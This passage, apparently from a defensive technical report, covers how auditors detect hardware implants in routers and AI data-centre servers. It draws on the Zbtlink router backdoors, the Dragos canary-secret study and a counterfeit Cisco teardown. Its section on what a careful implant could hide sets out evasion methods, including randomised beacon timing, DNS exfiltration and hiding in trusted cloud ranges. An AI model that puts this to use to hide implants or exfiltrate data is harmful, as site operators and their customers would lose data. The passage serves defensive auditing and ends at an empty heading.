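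Once connected, the program sent 39 bytes. The first 33 held a label for the type of device and the last six held the router's hardware address. The program then ran whatever the server sent back, with full control of the router. If the server sent one reserved word, the program opened a second connection through which a person could type commands directly. Neither side had to prove its identity and nothing was encrypted, so anyone who controlled the destination, or any point on the route to it, could take over the router.

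Baines confirmed this by experiment. The researchers wrote a server that imitated the real one and waited for the router to connect. About two seconds later, the router connected and sent its 39 bytes, and the researchers were soon running commands on it with full privileges. This is much stronger evidence than a suspicious program name, because it shows what the hidden function can do.

They also examined the firmware on Zbtlink's download page and found the program in 21 files covering 20 models. Those files contained only six versions of the program, according to the digital fingerprints Baines published, and one version appeared in nine files. Most of the code came from a small remote-control tool that someone posted on GitHub in 2015 and never updated.

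The figure of roughly 35 seconds between the program's repeated contact attempts comes from NVD's *CVE-2026-66747 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws. VulnCheck supplied the entry's text, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding. A router that reached its server might have kept one connection open instead of retrying, and a search for regular new connections would have missed it. Analysts have to search separately for long connections to unknown addresses, which are also suspicious.

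VulnCheck estimates that at least 100,000 of the routers are in use. WaterISAC's *Backdoor Identified in Chinese-Made Zbtlink Router Firmware* (2026), an alert for American water companies, repeated that estimate. CADE's *Researchers report backdoor in Zbtlink routers affecting thousands of devices* attributes it to Baines and adds that the exact number and location of active devices are unclear.

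### Was it a support tool?

Zbtlink disputed the program's purpose but did not deny that it existed, which is probably the best confirmation from outside VulnCheck. According to TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors*, the company said the feature was only for after-sales maintenance, generally remained only on sample units and would not be in mass-produced routers. That is hard to reconcile with its presence in 21 files that Zbtlink offered to the public. The company later withdrew the affected firmware and suspended sales of the routers. It also said the tool worked only with a customer's explicit permission and that nobody had ever used it without authorisation, according to Dunya News' *Chinese router maker suspends sales after researchers uncover security backdoor* (2026).

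Baines replied that VulnCheck had found no way for a customer to give or refuse permission. He also argued that Zbtlink could not know whether anyone had misused the program, because it would accept commands from whoever answered. Both points are convincing, but neither proves that Zbtlink was spying. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reported no public evidence that the program had been used against customers. Experts disagreed about whether it was included intentionally, left in by mistake as a maintenance feature, or added in a supply-chain attack.

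The program still counts as an implant because, by Zbtlink's account, somebody added it for a purpose, and its false name concealed it. An owner should respond in much the same way whether that purpose was support or espionage, because either way a stranger could take control of the router.

VulnCheck did not warn Zbtlink before publishing. Baines argued that advance notice is meant to give a vendor time to fix a mistake, and that someone had evidently put this function there deliberately. No corrected firmware was available, so he advised owners to replace the routers, or at least restrict their outbound connections and treat the networks behind them as untrusted. He also told owners to search their purchasing records by model number, because Zbtlink makes the same hardware for other brands.

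### DARKLANTERN and SPEAKINGSTONE

VulnCheck next bought an $88 router on Amazon from a small company in New York. Baines reports in *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* that its label, appearance and the first digits of its hardware address all pointed to Zbtlink's parent company. The router's 2019 firmware was older than ENDLESSDOORS and did not contain it, but VulnCheck found two other hidden functions, both started by a program meant to check the internet connection.

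One of them, DARKLANTERN, opens no connections of its own and waits for a message from the internet. The router's firewall let such messages through by default. A 19-byte request made the router return its model, firmware version and hardware address, and another kind of message could run commands on it. VulnCheck scanned the internet between 18 and 21 August and received replies from 203 devices in 22 countries. The replies listed 16 different models.

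The other, SPEAKINGSTONE, sends beacons that each contain the router's model, firmware version, hardware address, Wi-Fi name and location coordinates, among other details. Whoever controls the server can run commands, read the router's password for its internet provider, or redirect the web addresses that the router's users look up. On the router from Amazon, SPEAKINGSTONE was set to contact a domain name that resolved to the same Alibaba address in Shenzhen that ENDLESSDOORS used.

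SPEAKINGSTONE also had a backup domain, which its programmers had split into short fragments so that a simple text search of the firmware would not find it. Nobody owned the domain, so VulnCheck registered it and set up a server to receive the beacons. By 21 August, 392 devices had made contact. All but two were in China, 83 per cent were on China Mobile's network and 363 were the same model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-74232* (2026), published on 27 August as an official entry for the flaw, lists 15 affected models.

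Baines concludes that SPEAKINGSTONE is domestic Chinese surveillance technology. The evidence shows clearly what the devices sent, but not who ordered the function or whether anyone used it to watch people. Mobile companies often manage their customers' routers remotely, which could explain why so many identical devices were on one network, but not why someone hid the backup name.

The second router shows the risk of searching only for known signs. A search for the files, ports and names that VulnCheck published for ENDLESSDOORS would have found nothing on it, and only the shared address in Shenzhen might have exposed it. An audit limited to connections opened from inside would also have missed DARKLANTERN. Gridinsoft therefore advises administrators to examine incoming traffic separately from the connections a router starts. It also advises against sending public test code to a router just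 to see whether it answers.

### Why most alarms are false

Much legitimate equipment regularly contacts outside addresses. Devices check for updates on a timer. They also correct their clocks by contacting a time server, commonly every 64 to 1,024 seconds, and such a device can score as close to 0 as any implant. Some power units send measurements to their manufacturer's website, where customers can read them. Such a unit may send small encrypted messages to a rented cloud server every minute, much as a spying device would.

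Even an accurate detector would create a lot of work at a large site. A hundred racks built to NVIDIA's GB200 design contain 7,100 BMCs. If a detector wrongly flagged one BMC in a thousand each day, staff would have to investigate about seven false alarms daily. They could easily spend a year doing this without finding an implant, and they might stop looking carefully after a few months.

Removing the innocent causes of outbound connections is better than repeatedly explaining them. If the site runs its own time server and store of approved updates, no BMC needs to contact the internet for either. The operator can also switch off a power unit's cloud reporting and read the measurements locally. Any regular outbound contact that remains is then much more likely to deserve attention.

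Even then, an odd destination is not proof of spying, as the NanoKVM's contact with Chinese servers for updates showed.

### What a careful implant could hide

An implant's designer can make the timing irregular. If the delay varies randomly by up to 50% either way, a 35-second beacon scores about 0.29, which is still low enough to look unusual. If the delays follow the same pattern as the gaps between random events, the score rises to about 1 and the method fails. The implant can also make contact rarely, and a test of regularity needs more than one event. An implant the NSA reportedly placed in equipment bound for Syria took several months to make its first contact.

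The destination can be one the site already trusts. Many organisations permit whole ranges of a large cloud provider's addresses because one of their suppliers uses it, but anyone with a credit card can rent a server in the same range. An allowlist is much safer if it names the exact service and the devices that may use it, although someone has to update it when suppliers' addresses change.

Data can also leave inside permitted traffic, commonly DNS lookups. A site may block every connection from its management network but still let devices look up domain names through an internal server, which forwards the requests outside. An implant can put stolen data into the name it looks up, and whoever runs the DNS server for that domain receives it. At roughly 150 bytes per lookup, a device making 2,470 lookups a day could send about 370 kilobytes daily, enough for many passwords and a full inventory.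 The defence is to answer only a short list of names on the management network and log all other requests.

Altered firmware is even harder to catch in a component that legitimately contacts its manufacturer. The firmware could add a few bytes to an encrypted support message, which would still go to the expected address at the expected time. The auditor would need the manufacturer's help to decrypt the message, or would have to examine the firmware. Traffic records also cannot show data that never crosses the site's cables, such as data sent through a device's own cellular modem.

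### Why blocking by default helps twice

If the management network blocks every outbound connection not on the allowlist, an implant such as ENDLESSDOORS can't reach its server or receive commands. This protects the site even if the auditor never finds the implant.

Blocking also makes the implant much easier to find. When BMCs have no permitted outside destination, the first blocked attempt is an anomaly. A program that retries every 35 seconds would add about 2,470 entries to the firewall log each day, all from one internal address. On an open network, the analyst needs statistics to pick out the implant's few thousand contacts from millions of ordinary connections.

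This works only if someone reads the log, so Baines tells owners to create an alert as well as a block. They need alerts on both the DNS server and the firewall. If the DNS server blocks a lookup, the device never learns the address and makes no connection attempt for the firewall to log. A device with the address built into its firmware skips the lookup, so only the firewall can detect the attempt. ENDLESSDOORS used both domain names and built-in addresses.

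Blocks often fail in practice. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers and found some BMC networks open enough to reveal information about other customers. On one cluster, the provider had created a private group for each customer on the accelerator network but left the original shared group active, and the testers could see 532 names and endpoints. Another provider did not enforce blocking between customers' software by default. This, along with outdated software and an exposed control service, let the testers run code in a second account they owned.

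An auditor should test the block on outbound connections instead of relying on a diagram or a settings page. The simplest way is to connect a laptop to a spare management port and try to reach an outside address that the site does not permit, both by domain name and by IP address. The test should cover both internet addressing systems, IPv4 and IPv6, because administrators sometimes write rules for only one. The attempts should fail, and the staff who watch the logs should notice them without being told.

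Blocking outbound connections stops remote support until someone approves it, and a technician with an urgent repair may add a broad exception and forget to remove it. Each exception should have a named owner and an expiry date. Blocking causes much less disruption on the management network than on the user-facing one, where servers legitimately contact many outside services, because a baseboard management controller (BMC) can do nearly all of its work without connecting to anything outside the building.

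## How can auditors find a device that stays silent or uses its own radio?

Firewall logs and network taps record only traffic that crosses the site's cables. An implant can avoid them by staying dormant, storing what it collects until someone retrieves it, or sending data over its own radio. To find it, auditors have to look for its physical effects, such as radio signals or power draw, or for signs that someone has used the stolen data.

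Until a sleeping implant wakes, it sends nothing, so its traffic record is the same as a clean machine's.

An implant that only stores data never needs the network. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, enough for a trillion-parameter model. Someone has to retrieve the card, but they need not break in, because a faulty tray often goes back to its supplier for repair with anything hidden inside it. Many sites remove the disks first, but that would not help if the data were on a chip elsewhere on the board. A cautious operator logs every part that leaves the building and destroys the most sensitive ones instead of returning them.

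A device with a cellular modem connects straight to a mobile network, so no rule on the site's firewall would stop it.

### Unlisted radios in inverters and port cranes

The best-known reports of unlisted cellular radios come from other industries. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in an article republished by TechCentral, that American experts who take grid equipment apart to check its security had found communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for use on the grid. The product documents did not list these devices. Utilities usually put a firewall between an inverter and its manufacturer in China, but a separate radio could bypass it.

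The Reuters story rests on two unnamed people. Only one said that cellular radios had turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, so there is no way to tell whether such radios are common. pv magazine repeated the claims in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) but said it could not verify them. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources.

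An unlisted radio may have an innocent explanation. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that solar equipment often has radios for remote readings, and that manufacturers save money by using one multi-purpose chip in many products. An auditor who finds a radio should check whether it has an antenna and, if it is cellular, an active SIM card, because a radio with neither may be an unused feature of a multi-purpose chip.

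The evidence about port cranes is better because two committees of the US House of Representatives endorsed it. Their Republican-led report of September 2024 described cellular modems in cranes made by the Chinese company ZPMC. According to The Record, the committees found that American ports had not requested the modems and that the contracts did not include them. Angell (2024), in *Covert entry*, adds that ZPMC installed modems even for customers who had declined remote monitoring. Declining a service in a contract evidently does not guarantee that the supplier will leave out the hardware for it.

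The committees called the modems a backdoor, but also said they were meant to collect data on how the equipment was used, which manufacturers normally want. They recommended steps to disable the modems. Dark Reading's *Concerns Over Supply Chain Attacks on US Seaports Grow* warned that this would probably hamper maintenance. The modems were undocumented in that buyers had neither ordered nor agreed to them, but the report did not establish that anyone had used them for spying.

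### Surveying the hall for radio signals

In a radio survey, an auditor looks for transmissions that the operator cannot account for. The auditor either walks the aisles with an antenna and a spectrum analyser, which shows signal strength at each frequency, or installs permanent sensors around the hall.

Cellular modems are fairly easy to detect while they are transmitting, because they have to reach a mast that may be a kilometre away. In open space, the received power is

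received power = transmitted power × (λ ÷ 4π*d*)²

where λ is the wavelength and *d* is the distance. A typical 4G modem transmits up to 0.2 watts. At 1.9 gigahertz, a frequency that mobile networks commonly use, about 0.3 millionths of a watt would reach an antenna of standard gain ten metres away. If the server's metal case blocked 99.9 per cent of that, the remaining signal would still be more than a thousand times stronger than an ordinary cellular receiver needs. Metal may even make the modem more conspicuous, since modems raise their power when reception is poor.

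Unlike in open space, signals in a real hall bounce off the racks and can cancel each other out, so the reading may change sharply when the auditor moves the antenna by a few centimetres. The reflections also make it hard to tell which rack a signal came from. Power supplies and fast circuits add electrical noise, which can hide a weak transmitter. A Bluetooth device sending one milliwatt to a receiver in the next room is 200 times weaker than the modem in the example, and a survey could easily miss it.

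The hall also contains legitimate transmitters, including phones, door locks and temperature sensors. Bastille, which sells radio-detection systems, predicts in its webinar *AI Data Centers & The New Security Landscape* that automated data centres will use more wireless equipment for robots and sensing. Auditors can make a hidden device easier to pick out by keeping phones out during a survey, listing every approved transmitter, and comparing the results with a radio recording of the empty hall made before the racks arrive.

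Timing is usually a bigger problem than signal strength. If an implant transmits for a few seconds once a week, an eight-hour survey has about a 5 per cent chance of catching a transmission. Permanent sensors avoid that problem, though a sensor that scans one frequency band at a time can still miss very short bursts.

Bastille's chief technology officer, Brett Walkenhorst, told the webinar that someone had found a rogue cellular hotspot in a server rack. It connected to another device in short bursts and sent data to the cloud, bypassing the corporate firewalls. Operators worry about this scenario, but this is an anecdote from a company that sells the remedy. Bastille's summary doesn't include the site, the date or who installed the hotspot. An employee might have installed it to get a faster internet connection.

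Bastille also argues that shielding a whole data centre is impractical, because seals wear out and every pipe and cable needs a hole in the shield. Bastille has an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem is real. Oracle has agreed to put Bastille's sensors in its AI data centres. This shows that one large operator takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the sensors work.

An operator can measure a survey's detection rate by having a colleague hide small transmitters in the racks without telling the survey team. Even if the team finds all of ten hidden transmitters in a short trial, the result is still statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent.

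A search for radio transmissions cannot find a radio that is switched off. A nonlinear junction detector can find some unpowered electronics by sending out a radio signal and detecting the signals that semiconductors send back at multiples of its frequency. It is useless inside a server, because the server's own semiconductors also respond. It may help with cable trays, door panels and other places that should contain no electronics.

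### Testing one unit in a shielded room

A metal-lined room keeps out nearly all outside radio signals, so any transmission the auditor detects almost certainly comes from the unit being tested. The auditor measures the empty room first, then the unit on standby power, and finally the unit running.

Auditors can miss a cellular modem in a radio-quiet room, because a modem normally transmits only after it has picked up a mast's broadcast. With no mast in range, it sends nothing. The auditor therefore needs a small test base station inside the room. If a hidden modem tries to register with the station, the attempt exposes it, even if the modem then rejects the test network as false. The exchange may also reveal the modem's serial number, which could help investigators trace its buyer.

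AI hardware is awkward to test in a shielded room because each power cable and coolant pipe can carry radio signals through the shielding. Filters and special fittings reduce the leakage but add to the cost. Testing on standby power is much simpler, but an implant connected to the main supply would be off during the test.

Cost limits how many units an auditor can test, which matters if only some of them contain an implant. If a fraction *p* of a large shipment is affected and the test never fails, the chance that *n* randomly chosen units include at least one implant is

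1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

One test is enough if the factory altered every tray, but if it altered one in a hundred, the auditor has to test about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Random sampling is unlikely to find a single altered tray among the 1,800 in a hundred racks, because a sample of 20 has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. The shielded room is more useful for testing a tray that already looks suspicious or whose shipping record has unexplained gaps.

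### Comparing power draw

Auditors can also compare a suspect unit's power draw with that of a trusted unit of the same model. They should do this while the server's main processors are off, because on a busy server a slight change in temperature or workload would hide a small implant's power draw.

Implants are hard to detect this way because clean trays also differ in standby power. Suppose that power varies with a standard deviation of half a watt, and that an implant adds one watt. An auditor who flags every tray that draws at least one watt more than the average clean tray will catch half the implants and wrongly flag about 41 of 1,800 clean trays. Raising the threshold to 1.5 watts cuts the false alarms to two or three, but it also cuts the share of implants caught to 16 per cent. More careful measurement won't remove this trade-off, because the trays themselves differ.

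A tray's own earlier reading is a better baseline than the average. An operator who measures each tray on arrival can look for an increase after a repair. This would expose something a technician added later, but not an implant that was already there when the tray arrived.

Changes in power draw over time can also reveal more than the average. A modem draws far more current while transmitting than while idle, which could produce short pulses on an otherwise steady standby supply. Fans and nearby equipment in the hall can produce similar pulses, so the test works much better on a laboratory bench at a constant temperature. It could still miss a sleeping implant, which may use only millionths of a watt, or one with its own battery, which may draw nothing from the server.

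### Waiting for the device to act

Some implants may stay silent for months, as the NSA's reportedly did in Syria. Auditors can therefore observe a new machine for longer before trusting it with valuable work.

How long auditors need to monitor a rack depends on how often the implant transmits. If transmissions occur at random with an average gap of *g* days, and the auditor would notice every transmission, the chance of catching at least one in *T* days is 1 − e^(−*T*/*g*).

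| Average gap between transmissions | 7 days of observation | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 7 days | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 30 days | 21% | 63% | 95% |
| 90 days | 7% | 28% | 63% |

A month of observation is therefore reasonable protection against an implant that transmits weekly, but poor protection against one that transmits every few months. These figures also assume the implant is already active, so one set to start after a year would pass all three tests.

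An implant designed to detect training might do nothing on an idle server, so the auditor should run a realistic training job with a worthless model and invented data. Moving the server's clock forward may trigger an implant that depends on the date, unless the implant has its own clock. Observing the server in the data hall is more realistic than observing it in an isolated test area, but the hall has more radio and electrical noise.

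Long tests are expensive because the hardware earns nothing during them. Operators can avoid some of that cost by continuing to observe the rack after it enters service, but an implant may then steal real data before anyone notices.

### Planting secrets and waiting for someone to use them

Auditors can also detect a leak by planting false information, which security staff call a canary, and watching for someone to use it. This works whether the thief sends the data over the network, by radio or on a memory card, because the evidence appears only when somebody uses the false information.

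HD Moore, who had examined BMCs and is now chief research officer at the industrial-security company Dragos, tried this on AI services. Moore (2026) reported the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Between July and November, his team sent almost two million prompts to widely used services. The prompts contained web links and login details, including working keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, the team used each secret only once, in one prompt to one provider. If anyone later tried a key, the team could look up which prompt it had come from.

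Dragos found evidence of attackers stealing data from three companies that host AI models. None of the companies knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos had sent during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained about 200 AWS keys. The attackers tested some of the keys within hours and tried to add their own users to the accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). The hosts were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly copied those too.

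Other companies' responses support the findings. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many AI hosts, removed three providers. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also announced that 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models, had lost their "zero data retention" status, which is meant to ensure that a provider does not routinely keep prompts. Some of those removals were only precautionary. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, so they may not be the three that Dragos found breached.

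A stolen key shows that somebody read the prompt, but not how. An implant on a cable, a dishonest employee or a carelessly stored log could each lead to the same login attempt. One host, Together AI, had to investigate its own systems to explain its leak, which did not involve hardware. An AI coding agent had mistakenly published a credential in a public code repository, and the credential gave access to a private store of customers' prompts. An outsider downloaded them, including five of the planted secrets, according to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026).

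It may even be uncertain which company leaked a secret. The Chinese edition of the anoni.net article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) explains that requests sent through a service such as OpenRouter often pass through several companies, each of which can read the whole prompt. A secret sent to one provider could therefore leak from another further along the chain. OpenRouter has begun checking where providers forward requests.

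The type of secret also affects how strong the evidence is. The Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its security system had been extracting web links from some prompts and automatically opening a portion of them. That may break a privacy promise, but it isn't evidence of an intruder. An attempt to use a stolen key is stronger evidence, and an attempt to create an account with it is stronger still, because some legitimate security tools test whether an exposed key works but have no reason to create accounts.

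An operator could adapt the method to narrow down where a rack is leaking. For example, staff could enter one false password only through a BMC's remote console and store another only on the storage network. If somebody used the first, the storage link would be an unlikely source, but the leak could have come from either the BMC or the laptop on which the administrator typed the password.

Planting many secrets helps because thieves may try only a few. If each stolen secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being tried, and a thief steals 2,000 planted ones, the operator has about an 86 per cent chance of seeing at least one used. But a spy who wants a model's weights or wants to read conversations doesn't need to log in anywhere, and could leave every planted secret unused for years.

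## How do auditors check hardware against its parts list?

Even an implant that never transmits is a physical object or a change to one, so auditors can look for it by comparing the rack with a record of what the rack should contain. Software can do part of this by reading the serial numbers that components report, which is quick enough to repeat on every server. Finding a component that reports nothing requires physical inspection with a camera, an X-ray machine or electrical probes. This takes much longer, so most buyers can inspect only a few of their servers.

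### What a bill of materials lists

A hardware bill of materials lists the components in a product, with their makers and part numbers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a standard layout in *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023). The agency's working group included staff from Dell, HP, Microsoft and Amazon. The layout also has fields for each component's place of manufacture, version and date code. For a chip, the list can also name the factory that made it and the site that packaged and tested it.

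Most products contain assemblies that the manufacturer bought ready-made, and each of these needs its own parts list. An AI rack contains trays, a tray contains network cards, and a card contains chips. If the list stops at the card, an auditor can use it to check that the card is present but not to check the chips on it.

CISA designed the framework mainly for questions about suppliers, such as whether a product contains parts from a banned company or how a factory shutdown would affect deliveries. It is less suited to finding an extra chip. It has a field for the quantity of each part but assigns that field to questions about supply, not security. Auditors need the quantity for security too, because an implant disguised as a capacitor might show up only as an extra capacitor in the count. The framework also has no field for a part's position on the board. That information is in the assembly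 drawings, which manufacturers are usually reluctant to share because a competitor could use them to copy the board.

CISA's scheme is voluntary and leaves open what right a customer has to see the list. The list describes the product at the time of sale, so a repair can make it out of date. It can name the company that supplied a component's firmware, but it does not cover the firmware's origin or whether anyone has changed it. A buyer should therefore negotiate the list before ordering, and ask for quantities, positions and approved substitutes as well as names.

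A detailed parts list stays useful long after the sale. If a government restricts another supplier two years later, the buyer can search the list for that supplier's parts. A certificate in which the vendor promised to comply with the old rules would not help identify them.

### Platform certificates and the check on arrival

A platform certificate is a signed list of the components in a particular machine. The manufacturer creates it at the factory and ties it to a secret key inside the machine. In many computers, that key is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that can sign messages with the key without releasing it. According to SoS-VO, the NSA's advice on acceptance testing relies on both TPMs and platform certificates.

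Diamond and colleagues describe how the method works on a Dell server. After assembly, Dell's tool records the server's components. The BMC generates a key pair, and Dell signs a certificate that contains the component list and identifies the key. The certificate stays in the BMC during shipping.

When the server arrives, the buyer's administrator connects it to an isolated network. The administrator starts it from a clean temporary operating system, because software already on the disk could falsify the results. Dell's tool then carries out the following checks:

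1. It reads the certificate from the BMC and checks that Dell signed it and that nobody has changed it since.
2. It sends the BMC a challenge that only the holder of the matching secret key can answer. Without this step, someone could copy a genuine certificate into a different server.
3. If either check fails, it reports a failure without comparing any components.
4. Otherwise, it reads the server's current inventory and compares it with the certificate. If someone has swapped or removed a listed component, the tool reports a mismatch and logs what it expected and what it found.

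The tool needs no internet connection. Intel's version instead keeps the factory record on a website, and the buyer downloads it using the machine's serial number. The record and the machine reach the buyer by different routes, so a thief who diverted the truck would have the machine but wouldn't control the record.

Diamond and colleagues gave Intel's tools another machine's component record and then the wrong certificate, and the tools rejected both. In a separate test, they changed the virtual hardware of a simulated computer, and the monitoring system detected the change. These tests confirm that the comparison works when a component reports a different identity. But they did not solder a hidden chip to a board to see whether the tools would miss it. They state that the work was not a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, and that they excluded any protection a customer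 could not verify electronically.

### Parts that do not identify themselves

Auditors compare the parts list with an inventory that software builds by querying the addresses on the server's internal connections. GPUs, network cards, disks and memory modules normally reply with their identity, but resistors, plain cables and Ethernet sockets have no circuitry to reply with, so the inventory omits them. It can also omit an implant that contains a complete computer, if the designer made the implant not reply.

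A chip like Trammell Hudson's, which sits on the connection between a controller and its stored firmware, does not need its own address, so an inventory tool cannot query it. A server that has all its listed components could therefore pass the certificate check with such a chip attached.

Even ordinary parts may be missing from the inventory. In the NIST project, Intel's laptop tool read the startup firmware, motherboard, chassis, processor, memory modules, batteries, power supplies, internal drives, keyboard, pointing device and network devices. This covers a laptop fairly well, but an AI rack also has GPUs, NVLink switches, optical transceivers, power shelves and cooling controllers. A buyer should ask which of these the certificate covers, since a passed check may cover fewer parts than the buyer assumes.

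A component can also report a false identity. BMCs do not check the descriptions they receive, so a counterfeit card could copy a genuine card's serial number. In the NIST project, each Seagate disk held a secret key, which it used to sign a timestamp sent by Intel's tool. A counterfeit that had copied only the serial number could not have produced the signature. This check would not reveal altered firmware in a genuine disk. To detect that, the auditor needs signed measurements of the firmware.

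The factory record could contain the implant. If someone added a component before the factory's tool ran, and that component replied to the tool's query, the certificate would list it as a normal part. Dell's or Intel's signature would prove that the company recorded the component, not that an engineer approved it. An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing the certificate with the model's bill of materials, which should come from the design department rather than from a scan of the finished machine.

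Repairs create a similar problem, because a legitimate replacement makes the original certificate wrong. Diamond and colleagues describe several remedies. Dell's technicians can generate a new component list, which Dell then signs. With Intel's system, the customer's administrator uploads the new configuration and receives an updated record. The owner can also issue a "delta certificate", which records only what changed.

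Anyone who can approve a new record can add an implant to the list of expected parts. Suppose a technician adds a rogue network card while replacing a failed disk, then uploads the new configuration. The tool would then treat the rogue card as a listed part and report a problem if somebody removed it. The operator should therefore keep every old certificate, match each difference between certificates to a repair ticket, and have someone other than the technician approve the update.

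### Custody records

A custody record lists who had the hardware, where and for how long. A useful one gives the serial number of each tray, the number on each tamper-evident seal, and the time and signature at every handover. Photographs of the seals make it harder to replace one unnoticed. The buyer should receive the seal numbers directly from the sender, because a driver who carries both the crate and its paperwork could replace a seal and change the paperwork to match.

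An intact seal is weak evidence that nobody opened the crate, because an agency that can open and repack shipments unnoticed, as the NSA did, may also be able to copy a seal. A broken seal is not strong evidence of tampering either, since customs officers open crates and warehouse staff damage them.

The NIST method does not depend on custody, because Diamond and colleagues designed the arrival check for a machine that came through channels the buyer could not verify, such as a shop. That is sensible for listed components, but the custody record may be the only warning of a silent implant. Auditors can also use the record to decide which servers to inspect first. A tray that spent 14 unexplained hours in a warehouse deserves more attention than one that travelled directly from the factory.

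### Photographs, X-rays and electrical measurements

In a physical inspection, the auditor usually compares the suspect unit with a reference sample, a trusted unit of the same model. The simplest method is to photograph both boards from the same position under the same light. Software can then align the images and highlight differences, such as an extra chip, a replaced part or untidy solder.

Most of those differences will be harmless. Factories often buy the same kind of capacitor from several makers, and the versions may differ in colour, size or printing. With a list of approved substitutes, the auditor can dismiss many of these differences without opening a second unit.

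Photographs also don't show components hidden under other parts. In a liquid-cooled AI tray, metal cold plates cover the main processors, and cables cover much of the rest of the board. To photograph the whole board, a technician has to remove the plates and cables, which takes time and could cause a coolant leak when the tray returns to service.

X-rays pass through plastic, thin metal and the board itself, so they can reveal a chip inside a network socket, solder connections underneath a processor, or a component buried between the board's layers. An X-ray would have been a good test of Yossi Appleboum's claim that a network socket contained a hidden chip. But thick copper and heat sinks block much of the beam, and on a board with many layers, the layers' shadows overlap. Computed tomography, which combines X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional image, separates the layers but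 takes much longer.

An X-ray shows a component's shape but not what it does. The images may match if a malicious chip has the same package and internal layout as the genuine one, or if only the firmware differs.

Measuring the electrical response of a board's power network can expose an added chip that cameras and X-rays don't show clearly, such as one under a heat sink. But temperature, probe position and normal variation between components also change the response, and a chip with its own battery might not be connected to the power network.

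| Method | What the auditor compares | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform certificate | Reported identities with a signed factory list | Swapped or missing cards, disks and memory | Parts that report nothing; altered firmware |
| Photographs | The board's surface with a reference | Added parts and signs of soldering | Anything under a cover or inside a connector |
| X-ray images | Internal shapes with a reference | Chips inside sockets or between layers | Altered firmware; a chip with matching geometry |
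| Electrical measurements | The board's response with a reference | Parts added to the power network | Parts that barely affect that network |

A physical test can miss an altered board or wrongly flag a clean one. When implants are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose that 10 servers in a shipment of 1,000 have an implant, and that a test catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean servers. It would flag about 9 altered servers and 20 clean ones, so about 69 per cent of alarms would be false. If only one server had an implant, about 96 per cent would be false.

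These error rates are illustrative, and the real ones depend on the board, the implant and the instrument. A detection rate measured on a small, simple board is a poor guide to the rate on a crowded AI tray. The buyer can measure the rate with a blind test that mixes a few modified scrap trays with clean ones. Because X-ray scans are slow, it makes sense to check many trays with photographs or electrical measurements and X-ray only those that look unusual.

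### When the reference sample is also altered

Comparing a suspect board with a reference board can only reveal differences between them. If the factory put the same implant in every unit, the two boards will match, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that both are clean.

The mathematics is simple if the auditor takes both units at random from a large shipment. Let *p* be the fraction of units with an implant. The comparison can reveal the implant only when one unit has it and the other does not, which happens with probability

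2*p*(1 − *p*)

When an auditor compares two randomly chosen boards from the same shipment, the chance that exactly one has been altered is about 2 per cent if one board in a hundred is altered. It rises to 50 per cent if half are altered and falls to zero if all are. A reference board from the same shipment therefore cannot reveal an implant that the factory added to every board.

The auditor can get a better reference by buying a unit through another seller, choosing one from a different factory or production date, or obtaining the design files. None of these guarantees an unaltered reference, because another seller may have the same supplier, and someone may have altered the design before any factory built the board. Dismantling one reference unit and examining each chip gives stronger evidence but destroys an expensive tray.

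As with power readings, a tray's own earlier images can serve as the baseline. If the integrator photographs and X-rays each tray before shipping, the buyer can take the same images on arrival and compare them to look for changes made in transit.

### The counterfeit Cisco switches

*The Fake Cisco*, a teardown published by the Finnish security company F-Secure in July 2020, shows what a thorough inspection can establish. An IT company had bought network switches that appeared to be part of Cisco's Catalyst 2960-X series, and some of them stopped working after a software update. F-Secure compared two of the counterfeits with a genuine switch.

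The counterfeiters had added a circuit to the board of one fake switch and built a similar function into the board design of the other, where it was less conspicuous. Both modifications were meant to bypass Cisco's secure boot, which checks that a switch's software is genuine before running it. The added circuit exploited a previously unknown flaw by changing data after the switch had checked it.

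F-Secure found no backdoor in either switch and concluded that the counterfeiters probably wanted to make money by selling cheap copies as Cisco equipment. They still needed an implant, because Cisco's software would not otherwise have run on their hardware. An added chip that interferes with the startup process is a serious finding, but an auditor must investigate further before calling it espionage.

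The owner discovered the counterfeit switches when an update failed after they were already in use, rather than by checking them against a parts list. A more careful counterfeiter might have avoided that failure. A counterfeit may also show no obvious signs of rework. The second fake's modification was part of a purpose-built board, so it needed no loose wires or extra circuit board. Without a genuine unit for comparison, an inspector could easily have accepted it as a normal Cisco design.

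F-Secure's finding of no backdoor is reassuring, but it covers only two switches and the functions that the researchers examined. The investigation also required specialists to trace circuits and analyse firmware by hand, which few buyers could afford to do for every model in a data centre.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers

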